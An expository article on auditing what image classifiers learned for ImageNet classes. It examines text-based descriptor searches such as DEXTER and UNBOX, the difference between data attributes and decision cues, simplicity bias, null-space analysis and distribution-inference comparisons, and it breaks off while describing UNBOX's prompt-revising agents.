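# Recovering what an image classifier learned from its training data, and checking it against the visual cues it uses

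## The question and the parts it involves

An image classifier is a program that predicts which of a fixed list of categories a picture belongs to. Developers train it on labelled photographs instead of writing its rules by hand, so what it responds to depends on those photographs as much as on what the labels mean. Several research groups have built methods intended to describe what a classifier has learned about a given category in a short list of terms. It is less clear what such a list is evidence of, or how to check it.

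Suppose an auditor can send pictures to a classifier and read its answers, but can't see its internal numbers or the photographs its developers trained it on. The auditor wants to know what the classifier learned to label "snorkel". It could be the breathing tube, a diving mask, a wet face or the blue water in the background. These usually appear in the same photographs, so a classifier that relies on the water will still get most snorkel pictures right, and the auditor can't tell from its accuracy which cue it uses.

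Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) tested this category in *DEXTER*. They had an image-generating program draw 100 pictures from the prompt "A picture of a snorkel mask", and the classifier labelled 41 of them as snorkels. When they added "young individuals and sharks" to the prompt, the count rose to 94. A shark is not part of a snorkel, so the classifier seems to respond to the surroundings. But the longer prompt probably did more than add sharks. It may have moved the whole scene under water, or put the mask on somebody's face, where it is easier to recognise. The auditor could repeat the comparison using only the classifier's answers, but the DEXTER search that found the phrase used the classifier's internal numbers.

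*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the auditor's problem without that help. Its method searches for words that describe a class, and the only information it uses from the classifier is the output probabilities.

### What the classifier gives out and what it learned from

The target classifier is the trained classifier under study. For each picture, it returns one probability per class, and these probabilities add up to one. Most of the experiments discussed here use ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, so the auditor gets 1,000 probabilities for each picture. These might be 0.62 for "snorkel", 0.21 for "scuba diver" and small values for the other classes.

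Because the probabilities must add up to one, each is relative to the others. A snorkel probability of 0.62 means that the classifier scores the picture higher for snorkel than for any of the other 999 classes, but the picture may not contain a snorkel. Even a photograph of something that belongs to none of the classes gets 1,000 probabilities, and one of them will be the highest. A search for pictures with a high snorkel probability can therefore return pictures without a snorkel, if they contain whatever separates snorkels from the other classes.

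During training, the developers show the program labelled images and adjust its weights, the many millions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the correct label. ImageNet supplies about 1,300 training images per class. These images are a sample from the training distribution, the larger population of labelled images, which includes every regularity in how people photograph things and how annotators label the results. Singla and Feizi (2021) recall a well-known example in *Salient ImageNet*, in which a network that learned to tell camels from cows failed on cows standing on sandy beaches because most of the cows in its training set had stood on green pasture. Grass was a useful predictor of the label "cow" in that population of pictures, although it is not part of the definition of a cow.

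A descriptor is a word or short phrase proposed to describe what the target classifier has learned for a class. For the class "dog sled", plausible descriptors include "sled", "huskies", "snow" and "winter clothing". The classifier contains none of these words. Even its class names are labels that people attach to numbered outputs (snorkel is number 801 in ImageNet). Every descriptor therefore comes from outside the classifier, such as from a fixed vocabulary or a language model, and the method must select the ones that fit.

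### White-box and black-box access

How a researcher can choose pictures to test depends on their access to the classifier. With white-box access, they can read its weights and the activity of every unit inside it. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the last layer before the output has 2,048 units, and the researcher can record which of them respond to which pictures. They can also compute gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel so that the classifier's probability for "snorkel" rises fastest. With black-box access, the researcher sees only the outputs, so they have to try different pictures and compare the probabilities.

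Access to images is separate from access to weights. Some alternatives to UNBOX need both the weights and a set of real photographs. DEXTER needs the weights but no photographs. UNBOX needs neither, so its user is closest to the position of a customer who buys classifications from a company that discloses nothing else.

Even so, UNBOX needs more information than some services provide. Early in a search, the snorkel probability may be well below one percent, and the search depends on detecting small changes in it (differences of more than one ten-thousandth count as progress or decline). A service that returns only the winning label would provide almost no information to guide the search.

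### The helper models

The target classifier takes in images and outputs probabilities, but a descriptor is text, so researchers use other trained models to translate between them and score the result. Four kinds of model matter for the tests, and each reflects what it learned from its own training data.

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. The generators here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it, guided by the prompt. DEXTER uses Stable Diffusion, and UNBOX uses the newer FLUX.1-schnell. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so a single picture is weak evidence. In the DEXTER experiments, Carnemolla and colleagues therefore generate 100 pictures per prompt and report the activation score, which is the percentage of pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class. The score is fairly steady. Over three batches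 of 100 pictures for the class "volleyball", it averaged 55.3 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The score can be steady even if the generator is biased, because a generator that tends to add the sea when the prompt mentions a snorkel will do so in every batch.

A captioning model works in the opposite direction and writes a sentence about a picture. UNBOX's evaluation uses one called LLaVA to describe training photographs, so that researchers can find the most common words for a class. Captions tend to mention things that have names and stand out. A caption will usually mention a diver or a boat but leave out the grain of a surface or a slight colour cast, even if a classifier depends on it.

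CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scores how well a text fits an image. It has one network for text and one for images, and both produce vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Its developers trained the networks together on pictures with their accompanying texts, so that a picture and its own text get similar vectors. The DEXTER experiments show a typical use on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The DEXTER search had found the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the water bird class and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the land bird class. Carnemolla and colleagues averaged the CLIP vectors of each group of words and checked which average each photograph's vector was closer to. If a land bird's photograph was closer to the water words, it probably had a water background. The classifier plays no part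 in that calculation, so a high CLIP score is evidence that a picture shows a harbour, but not that the classifier uses harbours as a cue.

Sentence embeddings are vectors for text alone. A language model converts each text into a vector, and researchers compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the calculation is the same. For its text comparisons, UNBOX joins a class's five best descriptors into one text and compares that text's embedding with a reference text's. Words that people use in the same contexts tend to get similar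 vectors, so "snorkel" and "scuba" can have a high cosine even though they name different equipment. The cosine measures relatedness but does not distinguish a part of a thing from its surroundings or from a near synonym.

### Two claims about the descriptors

Under the heading "Latent Training Semantics Recovery", Carnemolla and colleagues set out to test whether UNBOX's descriptors reflect (i) concepts present in the training data and (ii) visual patterns that influence the classifier's predictions. A descriptor can meet either condition without meeting the other.

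Suppose UNBOX returns the word "sea" for the class "snorkel", and the sea is visible in most of the training photographs. The claim about the data is then true. But the claim about the classifier's predictions is false if it gives the same probabilities after somebody replaces the sea with a plain grey background. The opposite can also happen. In one of UNBOX's examples, a classifier sometimes assigns the class "horizontal bar", the gymnastics apparatus, to pictures because of the straight edge of an unrelated object. The straight edge may well influence the prediction, but nobody describing the training photographs would think to list it.

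The two claims also require different evidence. Checking what the training data contained requires looking at that data or at a good sample from the same source. To check what influences a prediction, someone has to change a feature in a picture, keep the rest as constant as possible and observe the output. The snorkel auditor can attempt this second check with only black-box access, but cannot do the first. The claim about training data is therefore attractive, because if it held up, an auditor could learn something about a company's private photographs from the classifier's outputs.

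UNBOX, by Carnemolla and colleagues, is a preprint from March 2026. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists it under 2026 without a journal or conference. Five of its eight authors also worked on DEXTER, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Overlapping teams therefore developed both UNBOX and one of the three methods it is compared with, and chose the test classes. Such overlap is common in this field and does not count against the figures, but they are not an independent replication.

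### Thirty classes and two classifiers

UNBOX takes its test classes from DEXTER, which drew them from Salient ImageNet. To build that dataset, Singla and Feizi took the five internal units, or features, that contributed most to a classifier's prediction of each class and had crowd workers judge what each one responded to. A feature is core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear alongside the object without being part of it, as fingers do with "band aid". For DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues took all 15 classes whose top five features the workers had all marked spurious, plus 15 chosen at random from the classes whose top five were all core.

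| Top five features | Classes | Average activation score with the class name as prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All spurious | patio, sunglasses, horizontal bar, ski, howler monkey, volleyball, snorkel, baseball player, puck, balance beam, dog sled, miniskirt, space bar, bathing cap, seat belt | 43 |
| All core | daisy, lion, tiger, cello, bulletproof vest, golf ball, grocery store, magnetic compass, cowboy boot, jeep, library, rifle, tank, umbrella, bubble | 86 |

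The gap between 43 and 86 fits the idea that the classifier does worse when a prompt names only the object and leaves out its usual surroundings, but the gap could also have other causes. "A picture of a puck" scored 0 out of 100, which could mean that the classifier relies on an ice rink being in the image or that the generator draws poor pucks. The magnetic compass, a core class, scored only 6. Many of the spurious classes are also small things that people wear or use in a typical place, while the core classes include several large animals and vehicles that fill the frame.

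Both groups are extremes, and the test set has no classes with a mixture of core and spurious features. In the Salient ImageNet study by Singla and Feizi, workers marked 160 of 1,160 features as spurious, about 14 percent, across 232 classes. Classes with five spurious features out of five are therefore unusual, but they make up half of the test set. This is sensible for testing whether a method can find spurious cues where they are plentiful, but an average over the 30 classes is a poor estimate of how the method would do on ImageNet as a whole. The UNBOX team repeated the search three times on the same classes, which does not improve the estimate.

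The UNBOX team tested two classifiers with different designs. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which looks for small local patterns and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and lets every patch influence how every other patch is processed from the start. Anyone can download the weights and training images for both, so neither is a real black box. The researchers withhold the weights and images from UNBOX but use them to run competing methods and build reference answers. An auditor of a closed system could not check the result this way.

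The labels "core" and "spurious" come from crowd workers' judgments of features in a third classifier, a robust ResNet-50, which its developers trained on deliberately disturbed images because this makes its internal units easier for people to interpret. There are signs that the labels do not always hold for the other two. In the DEXTER comparison across classifiers, the generated reports describe "jeep" as biased for the ordinary ResNet50 but unbiased for the robust one. In UNBOX's own examples, ResNet50 responds to background vegetation for "daisy" and ViT-B/16 responds to classrooms for "library", although both classes are in the core half of the test set.

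## What a classifier's "training semantics" can mean

The phrase "training semantics" can refer to several things. Carnemolla and colleagues describe UNBOX's descriptors in different places as revealing the concepts a classifier has learned, the training distribution it reflects, and the cues behind its decisions. These meanings should be kept separate from one another and from the ordinary meaning of the class name.

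Label meaning is what the class name means to people. A dog sled is a sled that dogs pull, with or without snow.

Data attributes are what the training images of the class show. For dog sleds, this probably includes daylight as well as snow and huskies.

An attribute is represented if someone with white-box access could read it from the network's internal activity. To check for one, researchers usually leave the network unchanged and train a decoder, a small separate model that predicts the attribute from the activity of one layer. If the decoder beats chance on new images, the information is present in that layer, although the classifier's output may not depend on it.

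Decision cues are the visual features whose presence or absence changes the classifier's output. For example, the sea would be a decision cue for "snorkel" if replacing it in an image lowered the snorkel probability.

Any two of these can differ:

| Pair | A case where they differ |
|---|---|
| Label meaning and data attributes | A snorkel is a breathing tube, but the sea may fill most of a snorkel photograph. |
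| Label meaning and represented attributes | If every triangle in the training set is red, a network that learns the label "triangle" may represent the colour well and the shape poorly. |
| Label meaning and decision cues | In one of UNBOX's examples, typing scenes activate the class "space bar" even when the key is out of sight. |
| Data attributes and represented attributes | A complicated pattern may predict the label, yet no decoder can recover it from the trained network. |
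| Data attributes and decision cues | Daylight appears in most photographs of many classes, so it does little to tell them apart. |
| Represented attributes and decision cues | The last layer may contain information that has no effect on any class score. |

Some decision cues also have no name. Carnemolla and colleagues give "howler monkey" as a class where UNBOX can fail. Many of its ImageNet photographs show dense foliage, whose subtle combinations of texture and shape are hard to describe. Changing the prompt affected the probability only weakly and noisily, so the search oscillated without converging. A method that returns words can't directly express such a cue, and a list of accurate descriptors may omit the most important feature.

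### From a higher probability to the training images

The claim about training data rests on an inference. Pictures generated from the word "huskies" get a high dog sled probability, so the dog sled photographs in the training set must have contained huskies. This argument needs four premises:

1. The generated pictures show huskies, and the huskies are what raises the probability.
2. The classifier responds to huskies specifically, and not to anything that looks similar.
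3. The classifier acquired this response from its training images.
4. An attribute that raises the probability of a class was common in the images of that class.

The first premise depends on the generator and the other helper models, which can introduce words and scenery of their own.

The second premise will often be false, because developers want classifiers to respond to things not in the training set. A classifier that learned from photographs of huskies will probably also respond to wolves. A search over words could then return "wolves" for the class "dog sled" even though no training photograph showed a wolf. At most, the auditor can conclude that the training images contained something that looks like a wolf to this classifier.

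The third premise leaves out what was in the network before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained decoders on networks with random starting weights. Some of their pictures showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The decoders identified either letter from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, with more than 60 percent accuracy, where chance was 4.3 percent. An untrained network has no useful class predictions, but its starting state affects which features it will learn to use. Many developers also start from weights trained on a different, larger image collection, so a cue may come from that collection. An auditor of a closed service usually can't rule this out.

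The fourth premise is mistaken because the probability it uses compares classes and does not measure how common an attribute is within one class.

### A toy example with one attribute

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with equally many training images, and a single attribute, snow, that is either present or absent. An ideal classifier returns the true probability of each class given what the picture shows. By Bayes' rule, its log-odds for A when it sees snow are:

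ln [P(A | snow) / P(B | snow)] = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + ln [P(snow | A) / P(snow | B)]

The first term on the right is zero because the classes are equally common. The second is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of snow in A divided by its frequency in B.

| Snow in class A | Snow in class B | Likelihood ratio | Shift in log-odds | Probability of A with snow | Probability of A without snow |
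|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 8% | 2% | 4 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

If snow appears in 80 percent of both classes, or in 20 percent of both, the ideal classifier is the same. It returns 0.50 for every picture, so no number of queries can recover how common snow was. If snow appears in 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B, seeing it shifts the log-odds by ln 4, or about 1.39. The shift is the same if the figures are 8 percent and 2 percent. A search for words that raise the probability of A would give "snow" the same score in both cases, although 92 percent of the class A photographs in the second case have no snow.

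An auditor could do better by also testing pictures without snow. If r₁ is the odds of A with snow, r₀ is the odds without it, and the classes are equally common, then the frequency of snow in B is (1 − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀). Multiplying this by r₁ gives the frequency in A. For odds of 4 and 0.25, this gives the correct frequencies, 20 percent in B and 80 percent in A. When snow is equally common in both classes, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. So an auditor can in principle recover the frequencies from the outputs, but only if they differ between classes, the classifier is ideal, the auditor knows the class sizes and the pictures differ only in snow. UNBOX ranks single words by the probability that their pictures receive, and doesn't attempt this calculation.

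The problem is worse in real photographs because they have many attributes at once. Suppose that every A photograph shows a sled and no B photograph does. The sled alone then determines the ideal classifier's answer, so adding or removing snow changes nothing, even if snow appears in 80 percent of A photographs and 20 percent of B photographs. With 1,000 classes, rare attributes can also be strong cues. If sharks appear in 1 percent of snorkel photographs and 0.1 percent of all others, a shark multiplies the odds of "snorkel" by ten.

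### Which predictive features a network learns to use

When several attributes predict the same label, an ideal classifier weighs each by how informative it is, but trained networks often don't. Two studies from 2020 are the usual starting point for this finding. The networks they used are now old, but both studies included ResNet-50, one of UNBOX's two target classifiers.

Hermann and Lampinen generated 100,000 pictures from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, so they could control how well each feature predicted the label. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, a decoder could identify the colour from the trained AlexNet almost without error. Shape was much harder to decode, and in some layers harder than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the network represented shape better than texture. In both cases, the feature that the trained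 network represented better was the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

They then tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable but difficult one, using strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of pictures. The difficult feature matched the label 90 percent of the time. A small network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80 percent of the time. The difficult feature was also hard to decode from the network unless the network was using it. The training set had only 256 examples, which may have made the difficult feature harder to learn.

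Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme version in pictures. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four kinds of network reached 100 percent accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the vehicle halves among the test pictures, the networks' outputs stayed essentially the same, but shuffling the digits made the outputs useless. The networks could have learned the vehicles, since one of them reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

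A search for descriptors in such a classifier should return words for digits and none for cars or trucks, even though a vehicle filled half of every training image. A missing descriptor is therefore weak evidence that the attribute was missing from the data.

The digits were the better predictor in that experiment, so relying on them was reasonable. In another test, with artificial numerical data, Shah and colleagues gave fully connected networks one simple feature that allowed 95 percent accuracy and several complex ones that each allowed 100 percent. The networks relied only on the simple feature and stayed at about 95 percent. Without it, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100 percent.

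*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the label) from its availability (roughly, how easily a network can extract it). In experiments that varied the two separately, deep networks departed from the statistically optimal classifier and sometimes relied on a more available feature over a more predictive one. The two properties may not be fully separable in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a misleading feature's measured availability increases with its correlation to the correct label. The paper's measure of availability can also miss a shortcut if the network learns another one first.

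*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that how strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on factors such as when the network learned it. A strongly represented feature therefore does not necessarily have a large effect on the output.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to ordinary photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the early results come from partly artificial datasets because "feature" has no general definition. The paper provides a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. ImageNet classifiers probably also neglect some informative attributes, but these experiments can't show an auditor which ones.

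### Information that does not affect the scores

Networks can also represent information without using it. *Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, CVPR, 2026) introduces SING, a method for describing such information in words. SING needs white-box access.

It starts from the last step of the classifier. In ResNet50, the 2,048 units before the output give a list of numbers, f, for each picture. The output layer multiplies f by a table of weights, W, to get 1,000 class scores, and the classifier converts these into probabilities. Because f has more entries than there are classes, it is possible to change f without changing any score:

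W(f + ν) = Wf + Wν = Wf, whenever Wν = 0

The changes ν that satisfy this condition form the null space of W. For ResNet50, it has at least 1,048 dimensions, so more than half of the directions in which f can vary have no effect on the answer. When Yadid and colleagues tested this, null-space changes left the scores almost unchanged, while random changes of the same size shifted them noticeably.

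To interpret these directions, they trained a translator, a linear map from the classifier's f to the vector that CLIP gives the same picture. They could then translate f with and without its null-space part and measure two angles. The image score is the angle between the two translated vectors and measures how much the content changed overall. The attribute score is the change in the angle to the CLIP vector of a text such as "an image of a jellyfish". In their illustrations, attribute scores below about 3 degrees and image scores below about 10 degrees correspond to barely visible changes.

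They applied this to five ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 feature vectors for each. For DinoViT, a vision transformer, removing the null-space part usually changed the angle between the features and their class name by less than one degree. The effect varied more across classes for ResNet50, with larger changes for classes such as "porcupine" and "sports car".

In another test, the researchers moved features of sports cars towards "an image of a jellyfish", using only null-space changes and fixing the image score at 40 degrees. The average attribute scores were:

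| Classifier | Attribute score towards "jellyfish" (degrees) |
|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 12.4 |
| ResNet50 | 12.0 |
| ResNeXt101 | 11.2 |
| BiT-ResNet | 9.2 |
| DinoViT | 5.0 |

According to the translation, the content moves part of the way from a car towards a jellyfish, while the class scores stay the same by construction.

There are reasons to read these angles cautiously. In the supplement to *Make it SING*, the translated vectors have an average cosine of 0.89 with the real CLIP vectors, or an angle of about 27 degrees. That is larger than any effect in the table, although some of the error should cancel when both versions go through the same translator. The code there also gives DinoViT only 1,024 features, so its null space may have as few as 24 dimensions. Its low scores could partly reflect this limited room for changes, not only better training. Finally, there may be no photograph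 that would produce the altered features, since swapping a car for a jellyfish in a real picture would also change the part of f that the scores depend on.

SING can also suggest possible cues. Among 30 concepts that Yadid and colleagues compared with DinoViT's features for "Arabian camel", "desert" was the closest in angle, and removing the null-space part of the features made little difference. So information about the desert seems to lie in the part of f that can affect the scores. A spurious cue would have to be there, but the angle doesn't show how much the desert contributes to the camel score.

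An auditor with black-box access can't make any of these measurements. Two internal states that differ only in the null space produce identical probabilities, so a descriptor search can't tell them apart.

### Inferring the training data by comparison

Privacy research has developed ways to infer facts about training data from a model, but they start with much more information than UNBOX has. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) describes the problem as a game. A trainer picks one of two candidate distributions at random, draws a dataset from it and trains a model. An adversary, who knows both candidates, examines the model and guesses which one the trainer used. For example, the model might be a spam filter, and the adversary might have to tell whether 80 percent or 50 percent of the emails in the training distribution have a negative tone. The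 adversary's advantage is how often they name a given candidate when it is correct, minus how often they name it when it is not. Random guessing gives an advantage of zero.

Adversaries usually start by training their own models on data from each candidate distribution. In the black-box attack described in *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022), the adversary gives all the models the same inputs and checks which group's output probabilities are closer to the target model's. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), the adversary instead trains another classifier to recognise the proportion from the outputs. Suri and Evans found that simple black-box attacks often worked surprisingly well, and that white-box attacks could sometimes reveal as much as dozens of records drawn from the training distribution. They note that most earlier successes involved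 very different candidates, often with one proportion at zero or 100 percent.

The toy example's result, that equal frequencies leave no trace, holds only for an ideal classifier. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) identifies limited training data and a poorly suited model design as sources of leakage. A network trained on few snowy pictures may classify them with lower confidence, even if snow is equally common in both classes. An adversary can exploit such imperfections, but needs comparison models to recognize them.

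The version closest to UNBOX's claim is testing whether an attribute appeared in the data at all. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) treats this as a special case of the same game, where one candidate contains none of the attribute.

*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) describes how more recent work has extended these attacks from classifiers to image generators and language models. *QuanText* (2026) explains that an attacker can have a generative model produce many samples and count how often the attribute appears. This won't work for an image classifier, because it produces no images. In an UNBOX search, counting sharks in the generated pictures would reveal more about the generator's training data than about the classifier's.

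The snorkel auditor could still try the comparison by collecting their own photographs, training some classifiers with the sea in the snorkel pictures and others without it, and checking which group's probabilities are closer to those of the closed service. A descriptor such as "sea" would help the auditor choose what to test. The result would depend on how closely the auditor's photographs and training methods matched the company's. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the auditor would also have to train many large networks to test a single word.

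## Finding descriptors by searching over text

DEXTER and UNBOX build on activation maximisation, a search for an input that makes a chosen unit or class output as large as possible. Early versions changed an image's pixels directly, and people often couldn't recognise anything in the results. DEXTER and UNBOX instead change the prompt for an image generator, so the search produces text.

### From pixels to prompts

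Unlike training, activation maximisation keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the basic procedure. The researcher starts with random pixels x₀, computes which small change would raise the activation a fastest, makes that change and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

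Here ε is the size of each step. The researcher stops once the activation is high enough or after a set number of steps. The search needs white-box access but no photographs. It can also avoid an ambiguity in real photographs, where a unit that responds to a bird on a branch might be responding to the bird or the branch.

However, searches over raw pixels rarely gave a clear answer. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but looks like noise to a person. According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), such pictures rely on unusual correlations between pixels and activations that people may not perceive, and they are very different from natural photographs. The classifier does respond to them, but nobody can turn them into a description.

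Researchers therefore added a penalty R(x) for unnatural pictures and maximised a(x) − R(x). For example, the penalty can grow when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, which favours smooth pictures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) points out that this also suppresses real fine detail, including edges. The bell pepper pictures became easier to recognise but often showed several scattered pieces of pepper.

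A stronger constraint is to search only over images that an image generator can produce. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the search changes 4,096 numbers that a generator turns into a realistic image. They warn that this makes it unclear whether a visible feature comes from the generator, the target network or both.

These searches found context as well as objects. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), a search for the class "reel" that started from a picture of a fish added more fish rather than fishing reels. Nguyen and colleagues searched for pictures that would make a captioning model output "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches without birds. They then removed the bird from a real photograph, and the model still mentioned one. The edited photograph is better evidence than the generated branches because it shows what the model does when only the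 bird is removed.

In another of their experiments, activation maximisation did recover a property of the training images. They trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the generated pictures had the same wrong colours. But the swap affected every training image, so we can learn little from the result about attributes that appear in only some of them.

Another problem is that a class can have several typical appearances. *Feature Visualization* notes that optimisation generally produces one extreme example, which may show only one facet of what a unit responds to. For "dog sled", the example might show a team of huskies with no sled.

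*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) searches over prompts instead of pixels. A text-to-image generator converts each piece of a prompt into a vector, and DiffExplainer adjusts such a vector to raise the classifier's probability for a chosen class. It uses fresh random noise for each picture so that the result doesn't depend on any one image. For the class "bee", it produced flowers. The adjusted vector, called a soft prompt, need not match the vector of any real word, so a person still has to look at the pictures and decide what they have in common. Pennisi and colleagues also sketched a version limited to real vocabulary, which gave "a picture of flower cluster" for "bee". They report that the search sometimes gets stuck and produces unclear images, depending on its random starting point.

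### How DEXTER chooses words

DEXTER keeps the gradient but forces the search to use real words. For a prompt with several words, each step works as follows:

1. The program takes a template with six blanks: "a picture of a … with … and … and … and … and …".
2. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, scores each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary for every blank. By itself, BERT would favour words that are likely in ordinary text. DEXTER therefore puts a soft prompt of 768 adjustable numbers in front of the template, and these numbers change BERT's scores.
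3. A function called Gumbel-softmax picks one word for each blank.
4. A matrix converts the chosen words into the vocabulary of CLIP, whose text network Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts.
5. Stable Diffusion draws one picture from the completed sentence.
6. The target classifier returns the class probability. The program computes how each of the 768 numbers affected it and adjusts them.

The weights of BERT, CLIP, Stable Diffusion and the classifier never change. Only the soft prompt does.

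Step 3 solves a problem with gradients. A tiny change in BERT's scores usually leaves the chosen word the same, and occasionally it swaps the word for another. The gradient of such a choice is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction for improvement. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise gᵢ to the score lᵢ of each word and computes a weight:

oᵢ = exp((lᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((lⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

DEXTER generates the picture from the word with the largest weight, but computes the gradient from the smooth weights. The setting τ, which DEXTER sets to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on one word. The noise also makes the program try words that don't have the highest score.

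The matrix in step 4 has a row for each BERT entry and a column for each of CLIP's 49,408 entries. Each row has a single 1 in the column of the matching CLIP entry, or only zeros if there is no match. A word without a match would become a vector of zeros and spoil the prompt, so the search moves away from it. DEXTER therefore can't return a word that is missing from either vocabulary, even if that word names the decision cue best. A rare word that BERT splits into several pieces also can't fill a single blank.

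### The loss and the stored words

The main part of DEXTER's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the target class. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the loss by about 2.3, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so even small absolute gains reduce the loss substantially early in the search. Because p also depends on the scores of the other classes, the loss favours whatever distinguishes the target from similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two similar antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. Maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" tends to raise the score for "impala" too, whereas maximising the probability discourages this.

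In preliminary experiments, Carnemolla and colleagues found that this loss was not enough. The gradient has to pass back through the classifier, the generator, CLIP and BERT before it reaches the soft prompt, and by then it was so small that the search slowed down or failed to converge. They added a second task with a shorter path. For each blank, the program stores the word with the lowest average classifier loss so far, called a pseudo-label. The loss then also rewards BERT for predicting the stored words:

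L = −ln p − Σᵢ ln qᵢ(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the stored word for blank i, and qᵢ(wᵢ) is the probability that BERT gives it. The gradient of the second term has to pass only through BERT. Averaging over every time the program has tried a word makes it less likely that one lucky picture determines which word it stores.

They tested the addition on the 30 classes. The table gives mean activation scores:

| Prompt | Without the pseudo-label term | With the pseudo-label term |
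|---|---|---|
| One word | 23.73 | 43.93 |
| Several words | 11.83 | 75.43 |

Without the term, more blanks to fill made the result worse. More adjustable numbers didn't help either. In a smaller test on eight classes, the mean score fell from 87.75 with one adjustable vector to 44.50 with ten.

A descriptor may be missing from a list because the classifier ignores that feature or because the search never reached the word. In these comparisons, the classifier was the same with and without the pseudo-label term, but the weaker search found only prompts scoring 11.83, even though the class name alone averages 64.73.

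The pseudo-label term can also favor words that contribute little. When the target is a single class, every blank receives the same classifier loss, so a word that often appears next to an effective word will have a low average loss. For "snorkel", the search could keep "fish" because "mask" is in the same sentence. The activation score measures the whole prompt, so it can't show that each word matters either.

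Carnemolla and colleagues also recorded how the stored words changed during a search. In one search for "patio", the words began as "head" and "book", passed through "tree", "window" and "house", and ended as "courtyard", "terrace" and "patio". This class is in the spurious half of the test set, yet the search ended at the class name. A patio is a kind of setting, so this may be a special case, but it shows that searching on a class known for spurious features won't necessarily produce a list of spurious cues.

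For Waterbirds, the researchers instead ran four one-word searches per class, excluding the words they had already found. The exclusion forces some variety but still allows near synonyms, such as "seas" and "sea" for water birds, so the four words are not four independent findings.

A DEXTER search takes about 10 minutes per class on three H100 graphics processors, which are expensive chips for data centres.

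### How UNBOX works without gradients

UNBOX uses a language model to suggest changes to a prompt, and judges them by the classifier's probability for the target class. The search starts with the prompt "a picture of a random object". At each step, FLUX.1-schnell generates one picture from the current prompt, and the classifier returns the probability sₜ of the target class. UNBOX then turns this number into an instruction in ordinary language.

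It first checks whether the prompt is doing better than earlier ones. For this it keeps a moving average of past scores, in which recent scores count more:

s̄ₜ₋₁ = α sₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) s̄ₜ₋₂

The trend is the current score minus this average:

Tₜ = sₜ − s̄ₜ₋₁

UNBOX classes the trend as "up" if it is above 0.0001, "down" if it is below −0.0001 and "flat" otherwise.

The intensity measures how far the score is from a threshold:

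Iₜ = max(0, 0.01 − sₜ)

UNBOX classifies this value as "strong", "moderate" or "micro", which determines how large the next change should be. A lookup table has a short text for each combination. For example, if the score has risen but is still below 0.001, the text notes that confidence has improved but is very low, and includes an instruction to make large changes to the subject and context.

Two copies of gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, then revise the prompt. The feedback agent suggests a change based on the current prompt, the text from the table, the best prompts so far and the ten most recent attempts with their feedback. The updater agent applies the suggestion and returns a new prompt of at most 20 words. Its instructions are to keep the original subject unless the suggestion names another. Neither agent receives the picture or the name of the class.

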